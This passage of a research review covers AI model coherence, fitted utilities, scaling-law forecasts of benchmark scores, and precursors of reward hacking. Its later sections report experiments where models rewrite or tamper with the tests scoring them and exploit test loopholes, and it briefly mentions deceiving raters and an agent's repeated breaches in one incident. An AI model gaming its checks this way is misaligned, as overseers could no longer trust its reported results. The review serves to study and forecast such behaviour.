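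The flaw is less of a problem for the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio. Accuracy also hardly differed between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

Multiple-choice questions do not require a model to pursue anything over many steps. Hägele and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser whose goal they knew exactly, namely to find the lowest point of

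$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b)$$

Here $x$ is a position with four coordinates, $b$ is the lowest point, and the matrix $A$ sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. They made it curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, like a long valley with steep sides. The experiment had four stages:

1. A hand-written optimiser started from random points around $b$ and took 4,096 downhill steps of equal length from each. The researchers collected 20,000 of these paths.
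2. They wrote each position and the step taken from it as a string of digits, and trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the digits of the step from the digits of the position. As in ordinary language-model training, the network always saw true positions from the optimiser's paths.
3. Each trained network then started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps from each on its own. Every step began wherever its previous step had left it.
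4. The researchers compared the finishing points with $b$. The distance from $b$ to the average finishing point gave the bias, and the scatter around that average gave the variance.

Prediction loss fell as a power law of network size. Larger networks also followed the optimiser's path for longer, while smaller ones diverged from it early and stalled. Bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell much faster, so error-incoherence rose.

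For example, in a version with one coordinate and the lowest point at 0, a small network's runs might finish at 3, 4 and 5, and a large network's at −1, 0 and 1. Both sets of runs have a variance of about 0.67, but bias squared falls from 16 for the small network to 0 for the large one, so error-incoherence rises from 4% to 100%. The large network's average finish is at the lowest point, although individual runs often miss it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it over a long sequence of steps. If the same held for a large language model, its failures would look more like accidents than like a capable agent's pursuit of the wrong goal.

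The experiment supports only a weak version of that conclusion. Its training data contained a single objective, so no network had the chance to learn a competing one. RobertM argues that the small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were disposed to aim elsewhere. The measure of bias may also make networks seem better aimed at the target than they are. If the test runs began at points spread evenly around $b$, as the training paths apparently did, then a network that never moved would finish at $b$ on average and show no bias.

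The training method probably matters too. A network that has seen only correct paths gets no practice recovering from its own errors, so small errors accumulate. Reinforcement learning on the network's own runs would penalise every run that failed to reach the goal, and might reduce the variance sooner. The author who replied to RobertM defends extrapolating from small systems on the grounds that scaling laws measured on them have often held for much larger ones. That is true of training loss, but nobody has shown that the balance between bias and variance follows a similar law across such different tasks.

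### Are optimisers rare?

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A dynamical system is anything whose next state depends on its present one, and a language model writing text is an example. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means that a system picked at random has no chance of being one, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. They add that making a model optimise a fixed objective gets harder as its possible states and actions increase, and that random deviations accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them.

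RobertM replied, using an argument from the model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models write it because training does not pick systems at random. The author who answered him agreed and said this was the point, since every useful property takes work to train in. On that reading, the argument gives no reason to think training will fail to produce optimisers, because AI companies are doing that work. It does not settle whether a model would acquire the right goal before or after it becomes good at pursuing goals.

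The paper's most important concession concerns reward hacking. Its discussion divides bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The mesa part is the model's average departure from its training objective, and the spec part is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. The benchmarks in the paper have clear right answers, so the spec part was negligible. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training objective is flawed, the spec part would come to account for most of the error, because the other sources of error would shrink towards zero as models became more capable. In the highway experiment by Pan and colleagues, the flawed reward favoured stopping the car before it merged. A more capable model trained on that reward would stop more reliably, so its failures would become more coherent. The prediction of accident-like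 failures therefore applies only to goals that nobody trained the model to pursue.

### How to fit utilities to choices

The other research programme looks for a goal in a model's stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

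From these percentages they estimated a utility for every outcome, which is a number that stands for how much the model values it. Their method assumes that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next in a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. Its chance of picking $x$ over $y$ therefore depends on how far apart the two means are, compared with how much the utilities vary:

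$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \text{chance of picking } x = \Phi(z)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over $10 in 84% of trials and a horse over the kayak in 84%. If every variance is 0.5, mean utilities of 0 for the $10, 1 for the kayak and 2 for the horse fit both results, since $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84. These utilities also predict that the model will pick the horse over the $10 in about 98% of trials, a comparison the researchers have not yet recorded. If it picked the horse only half the time, no set of utilities could match all three results.

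The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models. These models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible combinations of three choices are circular. For the largest models, less than 1% of triples did.

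Some of the other results come closer to optimisation. More capable models valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible results. They also valued some states for what those states were likely to lead to, as a person might want a promotion for the salary. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Most of these comparisons rank models by MMLU score and include models from several companies, so the trend is with general capability and not strictly with size.

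### How far the preferences extend

A model's choices can be consistent without reflecting values. A model that always picked whichever outcome came first alphabetically would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. A better test is whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases in a sensible way.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took some of the same outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. To take an invented case, a drug might ease a few symptoms of a disease, ease most of them, or cure it. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers the drug that eases most symptoms to a new library, it should also prefer the cure to the library. A comparison passed only if the model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. These are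 the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle-sized one in both columns. The test is strict in that a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model that always chose the library would pass. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a value system that becomes steadily more coherent with scale.

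Another criticism is that forcing a choice can create a preference where none exists. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", regardless of the outcomes. They treat this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. But averaging removes only a habit tied to the letters. Graham and colleagues suggest that an indifferent model may also be swayed by weak associations with the words in an outcome, an effect that changing the order would not remove. They cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison when it was offered one. This casts doubt on the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

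Superficial changes of wording seem to be a smaller problem. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities were much the same across seven languages, and when prompts contained typing errors, labelled the options differently or followed long passages of computer code. The model's current task matters more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the context in which a model works and, according to Graham and colleagues, found that the values it expresses depend heavily on its task, whereas an optimiser with a stable goal should keep that goal when its task changes.

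### Preferences that do not affect effort

None of these choices requires effort or sacrifice from the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. The researchers fitted utilities for seven models, then gave each model tasks with either a high-utility or a low-utility outcome as the consequence. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Other language models graded the results without knowing which consequence the writer had been offered.

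The models did not reliably do better when the consequences had high utility. The comparison was designed to rule out simpler explanations, such as tasks on which extra effort makes no difference or graders who cannot detect it. The models may still have doubted that the consequence would follow, or they may do their best whatever is at stake. In either case, the utilities did not act as goals in these tasks. Naming a painting to save from a fire is also only a statement, so the 60% figure from Mazeika and colleagues does not show whether models act on the preferences they state.

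### Whether the findings conflict

The two main findings are compatible. Error-incoherence describes the mistakes a model makes when there is a right answer, while fitted utilities describe how well its choices agree with one another when there isn't one. A travel agent might always prefer the cheapest route and still make a different slip on each complicated booking. The agent's preferences would fit a utility function very well, and most of the agent's errors would be variance. The two sets of data also agree on the simpler question of whether larger models give the same answer more often.

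The researchers' forecasts do conflict. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail in ways that serve no stable goal, whereas Mazeika and colleagues think models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. Neither experiment follows a model pursuing its own goal through a long task, and the July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5 illustrates why that matters. If the model's nine breaches in 43 runs all count as the same mistake, the Brier formula gives an error-incoherence of 34/43, or 79%, so the failures would be classed as mostly random. Yet in the worst run, the agent kept working towards one result through many steps and several obstacles. In their replies to RobertM, the *Hot Mess* team acknowledged that they had not studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single run.

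Training can also change consistency without any change in size. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions on which contradictory answers are hard to excuse, including some about safety and self-preservation, and had models answer each one 20 times in their own words. On average, 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the equivalent of 1.06 different positions per question. They included Sonnet 4, which had switched between "A" and "B" on almost every attempt when Hägele and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. Versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on one narrow kind of text contradicted themselves far more. The version trained to write insecure code took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and described itself as something different from one attempt to the next. It had also become worse at mathematics, but other versions contradicted themselves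 without becoming worse at it. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored the original consistency in the two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers.

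## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they spend millions of dollars on it. They can use scaling laws to predict its loss, but they can't tell from a loss of 1.94 whether the model could pass a chemistry exam. Forecasters therefore usually predict loss from computing power, then benchmark score from loss. These are probably the most developed forecasts of what larger models will do, so their record gives some idea of how hard it would be to predict a change of strategy.

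### From computing power to loss to score

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the benchmark scores of two models in the open OLMo 2 family. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. They first trained 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of text. Training these took about 1% of the computing power used for the two larger models.

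In the first step, they measured each small model's loss, in bits per byte of text, on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. They fitted these losses with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary training loss.

The second step turns this loss, $L$, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which they fitted to about 1,400 snapshots of the small models:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

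Suppose, with invented values, that the curve runs from 25% (chance) to 100%, with its midpoint at a loss of 1.0 and $k = 10$. A loss of 1.00 then gives 62.5% and a loss of 0.95 gives 72%, so an error of 0.05 in the first step shifts the predicted score by over nine points. Between losses of 1.50 and 1.45, the score changes by only 0.3 points. Scores from small models on that flat stretch therefore provide very little information about where the score will start to climb.

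The forecasts were within two points of the true accuracy on four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, and about four points out on average. Predicting accuracy directly from size and data, without the loss in between, missed by more than 30 points. These are the relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Score predicted from the true loss | Whole forecast |
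|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The first step was inaccurate on CommonsenseQA, and the second was inaccurate on OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions. On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two steps compounded. The second step tended to have larger errors on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated between neighbouring snapshots, so these fluctuations gave some warning. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that small models' accuracy varies considerably between snapshots, and that bits per byte gives smoother trends.

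The MMLU result is less impressive than it looks because the accurate forecast was for a version of the test on which models start improving at smaller sizes. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts, whereas on MMLU the model usually has to choose a letter. Models learn to choose letters only at several billion parameters, and the researchers found letter-choice accuracy harder to extrapolate.

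### How often the second step works

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a law linking loss to the average score over many tasks, and left individual tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from that study individually. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

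Small changes in set-up could alter the result. CommonsenseQA had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another, which offered more answer options and differed in other ways. On a test of conversational question answering, one training corpus looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) seems to contradict this, since all its runs fell on a single curve from loss to score. But it averaged accuracy over five tasks, which can hide an irregular task. For tasks that were too hard for small models, it replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which avoids the second step.

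### How wrong answers weaken the link

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of the trouble with multiple-choice tests to the wrong options. Take the question "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" and three models of increasing size, with invented probabilities:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
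|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Oxygen | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Nitrogen | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong | Right |

Three transformations turn loss into accuracy. The first converts the loss into a probability, which doesn't change how the models rank. The second keeps only the probabilities of the four answer options and rescales them to add up to 1. The third marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

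The loss falls almost evenly from model to model, but the small model gets the question right and the medium model gets it wrong. Both give the correct answer 40% of the total probability. The medium model gives it no more than the small model does because it has also learned to associate oxygen with plants, and it now gives oxygen more than 40%. The small model divides the other 60% among the wrong answers so that none gets more than 40%.

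Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question correlated with computing power. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When the probability was rescaled to the available options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The correlation was weaker still when the score was accuracy, and using the Brier score did not restore it. A continuous score that removes an apparent jump may therefore still be hard to predict.

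These fluctuations may not cancel out over thousands of questions. If the small model moved the 0.02 probability it gave nitrogen to hydrogen, its mark would stay the same, but if it moved that 0.02 to oxygen, it would get the question wrong. A full forecast would need a trend in probability for every option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

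Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler correction, a loss that also takes the wrong answers into account. It raised the prediction error on MMLU for the larger target model from 0.7% to 20.2%. Their success with the ordinary loss suggests that a fitted curve can capture the average effect of wrong answers, at least where that effect stays similar as models grow.

### Counting very rare successes

Small models often score zero because they get only one attempt at each question. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model keep trying each question until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt 10,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 10,000, which an ordinary test would almost always show as zero.

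They stopped after one or two successes per question, so the estimates are crude. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 9 in 10,000, because a few lucky early successes raise the average a lot. Stopping at the second success gives an average of about 2 in 10,000.

If the loss on each token of an answer follows a power law, multiplying the token probabilities gives a law for the success rate:

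$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

Hu and colleagues fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in two series with different training text, and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best method fitted each question separately:

| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Programming, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
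| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The relative error is 0.05% in the first row, which the paper's abstract highlights, and 19% in the last row. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used in the fit. The method does not work on multiple-choice tests, because a model can pass them by guessing.

Some abilities grew faster than the law allows. In eight tasks about unusual patterns in a prompt, the success rate accelerated in five, and in the other three the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that tasks with several steps should grow more slowly than the law if each step follows it, so multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration. They suggest instead that a network contains competing methods for the same task. Suppose method A succeeds at a rate of $e^{-6N^{-0.2}}$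 and method B at $e^{-20N^{-0.8}}$, and the model uses whichever works better:

| Relative size | Method A | Method B | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 9% | 61% | 61% |

A forecaster who had only the two smallest models would be measuring method A and would predict 9% for the largest. Hu and colleagues found that a curve with two methods fitted their data better. This only weakly supports the idea that the models use two methods, because the curve has more adjustable numbers and they did not look for the two methods inside the network.

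### Making an ability appear earlier

Another remedy is to train weak models on the task itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this fine-tuning made an ability appear in models with a higher loss, and that more examples moved the threshold further. They treated the score as flat until the loss falls to a threshold $E$ and as a straight climb after that, and fitted the threshold to the number of training examples $D$:

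$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. An error of 0.1 is still considerable, since the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a difference in loss of only about 0.05 between Gopher and Chinchilla.

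On MMLU and school mathematics, the method could predict emergence in models trained with about four times as much computation as the smaller models, but on the other two benchmarks the limit was about twice as much. OpenAI had reported forecasting GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its computation, but only for abilities that those models already had.

Snell and colleagues also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest model in the family has 70 billion, so they could not test the forecast. They don't know whether fine-tuning creates an ability sooner or reveals one that was already there. They think the method may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

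### Reading an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the next step of a good solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to get useful measurements from models that would fail the test. They run the model once over an expert's written solution, without generating any text. At each token they record how well the model predicted the expert's choice, for example whether that token was among the model's five most likely. They then average over the last 1,000 tokens, and some versions give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain. Ten such statistics and eight weightings give 80 proxy metrics.

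The researchers used these for three kinds of forecast:

- They ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the metrics. A combination of metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true results, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text.
- They ranked 25 bodies of training text by how well a model with a billion parameters would do after training on each. Using tiny models and about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power, they put more than 85% of pairs in the right order.
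- They predicted the final scores of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.059 for a forecast from loss and 0.055 for one from computing power.

The metrics gave the best forecast on only five of those ten benchmarks, and their forecast for OpenBookQA was off by almost seven points. That test followed a single model through training, so it doesn't show that the method extrapolates from small models to large ones. In the ranking experiment, the "experts" were other language models, and a model might score well partly because its writing style is similar to theirs. Patel and colleagues have not tested the method on agents.

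### The best score for a computing budget

Two models initially trained with the same amount of computing power can score very differently, because developers train them further in different ways. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimate the best score that developers can realistically reach, rather than the average. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the models at any computing budget. They did this by penalising the curve 49 times as heavily for falling below a model's score as for lying above it by the same amount.

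For a model trained with $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about 1.7 times the number used to train Chinchilla, the estimated scores are 83% on following instructions, 56% on a harder version of MMLU, 54% on difficult competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of models from one period and counted how many models from the next period fell below them. On four benchmarks, the share was within two points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, more new models than intended beat the curve. In a separate estimate by model size, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A score predicted for a given computing budget is therefore of little use without a date.

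The tests covered only computing budgets that occurred in both periods, so they show that some of the curves are stable over time but don't show that the curves extend to larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training recipe could raise the attainable score without more computing power.

### How far small experiments reach

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined how small the models in a forecast can be. It fitted laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

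Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

Even a law fitted to thoroughly tuned models can be unreliable far beyond the data. When the researchers made several independent fits, each from 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the floor, the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. Assumptions about the floor also changed their comparison of two network designs. When each design had its own floor, the curves predicted that one would eventually overtake the other at untested sizes, but when both shared a floor, they predicted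 no overtaking.

For the second step, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. When the data changes, this no longer holds, and they conclude that small experiments can then predict large-scale results only to a limited extent.

On this evidence, a well-tuned forecast of loss is reliable for roughly a tenfold increase in model size, and a forecast of scores is reliable only on benchmarks where someone has already checked the link between loss and score. Other people's forecasts are hard to check because papers often omit necessary details. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

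### Forecasting a choice of strategy

All these methods depend on the same four assumptions. Most of these assumptions fail when researchers try to predict whether a larger model will start, for example, to deceive its raters or to plan ahead where smaller models answer directly.

1. The task is fixed. This assumption can survive, because researchers can put every model in front of the same locked door or the same flawed test. It is harder to maintain in long tasks, where an agent's early choices change the situations it meets later.

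2. There is a known right answer. This fails, since two strategies can earn the same score and no answer key lists the one a model will prefer. Researchers could name a strategy in advance and count each use of it as a success, but they would miss any strategy they hadn't thought of.

3. Small models give some signal. This fails if models switch at a threshold. In Steinhardt's deception example, a model that always picks the better-paying option would never deceive at a success rate of 80%, however many attempts researchers gave it. They would have to measure how well it deceives when told to, not how often it chooses to.

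4. The training recipe stays the same. This fails whenever developers change the rewards, because the rewards determine which strategy pays. A forecast based on the size or loss of the pretrained network that DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share, for instance, would have missed the large gap that Thaman found between their exploit rates.

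## Predicting when an optimising behaviour will appear

Researchers forecast benchmark scores by extending a curve that has already started to rise. There may be no such curve for an optimising behaviour, so they look for a precursor, a measurable internal or elicited change that comes before the behaviour becomes visible. Most of this work concerns reward hacking, which is easy to count.

### Why a behaviour is harder to forecast than a score

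A behaviour can be too rare to measure before training and still become common during it. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training, so a check of 100 stories would have missed it about 85% of the time. After 100 steps it appeared in 47.7%. "Copper" rose from 0.31% to 50% in 45 steps. The starting rates are all multiples of 1 in 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story.

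Forecasters can sometimes estimate how often a behaviour will occur without having seen a case of it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for harmful outputs, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how often queries more likely to produce such outputs will appear once a model is in use. The forecast covers what happens as a model receives more queries, but it doesn't cover how further training would change the model's behaviour.

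What a model learned earlier also matters. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles and a checking program that the models could tamper with. Only two learned to cheat under reinforcement learning. The researchers then first trained the other six to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. These models still cheated at a rate close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, went on to cheat in 80–90% of attempts at their peak. Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, never did, so neither size nor the starting rate would have correctly predicted the outcome.

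A behaviour may also start only once it earns more reward than honest work, so its timing depends partly on how much honest work earns. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests that scored their code. The models often did so in the first ten training steps, but their programs failed the rewritten tests too. They went back to honest attempts, earned little reward, and after about step 25 began rewriting the tests again, this time successfully. At step 20, the problem would have appeared to be going away. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, the models returned to cheating sooner. Similarly, in Steinhardt's deception example, lower ratings for honest answers would make deception the better-rewarded option sooner.

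### Understanding the tests before exploiting them

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang proposed a precursor of reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes. A complete set, which the model never trained on, measured the intended reward. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete set and under 10% on the complete one.

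At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of problems with finished solutions, some of them hacks, and asked three questions:

1. Does this solution solve the problem?
2. Would a limited set of tests accept it?
3. Is there a specific way it could pass such tests while failing the task?

Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The measures rose in this order:

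| Measure | Step at which it passed its threshold |
|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 |
| Reasoning about the gap | 103 |
| Combined score | 124 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 |

Sustained hacking means a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. The pass rate on complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on incomplete tests rose to 86%.

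The rise in the first measure at step 27 doesn't show that the model could tell a hack from a real solution, because the graders scored how clear and well-argued a judgement was, not whether it was right. At step 40, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

The stricter combined score is the share of the fixed hacks for which the model's answers to all three questions earn at least 4. It passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Beigi and colleagues used 0.35 to describe the curves and had not set it in advance as an alarm level, though nearby values gave the same order of events. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was about 0.15, and within about 20 steps when it was 0.55.

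Some evidence suggests that this understanding contributes to the hacking. When the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three measures, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test fell only from 61% to 59%. The removal also reduced partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so it did not simply turn hacks into honest work. The combined score rose about 45 steps before the model began giving more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding.

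### Snapshots that look safe

A precursor is useful only if it adds something to the hack rate itself. To test this, the researchers sorted 200 snapshots from before sustained hacking by their current hack rate and combined score, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low combined score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
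| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The top right cell is the important one because behaviour alone would have wrongly predicted which group would hack more. The snapshots in that cell hacked in less than 5% of attempts, but 20 steps later they hacked more than snapshots that had started at 15–30% with a low score.

However, the table controls for the current hack rate but not for the training step. The combined score rises throughout training, so a snapshot with a high score is usually a late one, and late snapshots are closer to the onset regardless of what the model understands. A forecaster who knew that runs of this kind start hacking around step 164 might do nearly as well by counting steps. A better test of the score would use runs that start hacking at very different times.

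### Switching the reward and switching it back

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, the researchers made copies of the model and continued training each under a different reward. One copy trained on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its combined score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought the incomplete tests back, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear the first time.

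The hack rate therefore measured what the model was doing under the current reward, while the combined score measured something closer to what it could do. This makes the score a good warning of hacking that could appear if the reward changes, but a poor forecast if the reward stays the same. During those 80 steps, a score of 0.73 would have predicted hacking within 20 steps, but no hacking occurred.

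The comparison between 22 and 164 steps probably overstates how much the earlier hacking mattered. The second count began with a model that still hacked 3% of the time and had already trained on coding for 260 steps. A better comparison would be a model trained on the complete tests from the beginning and then on the incomplete ones.

Other copies of the model trained on tests with two of the three loopholes closed. They moved to the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85–91% of their hacks. Their ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did, a much shorter warning than the original 40 steps. Under a random reward, the combined score fell back to about 0.15.

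### Three model sizes

The researchers repeated the training with smaller Qwen models:

| Parameters | Final combined score | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

They call this pattern threshold-like, which recalls the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues saw in simulated agents. But the hack rate also fits a straight line, rising by about the same amount with each doubling of model size. It rises 40 percentage points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (2.2 doublings, or 18 points per doubling) and 17 points between 7 and 14 billion (one doubling). On that line, a model with 3 billion parameters would hack about 26% of the time, compared with about 8% if there were a threshold at 5 billion. Three model sizes are too few to tell which is right. The paper also lists a 32-billion-parameter model in its description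 of the experiment but gives no result for it.

The results for the two sizes may not be comparable, because the 7-billion figures match those for the base version of that model, whereas the 14-billion model had been through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The instruction-tuned 7-billion model had a combined score of 0.74, close to the larger model's 0.78. Testing more sizes would help. So would several runs at each size, because Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that runs of the same size can split into successes and failures. Researchers may therefore need to locate two sizes, the smallest at which some runs learn the behaviour and the smallest at which most do.

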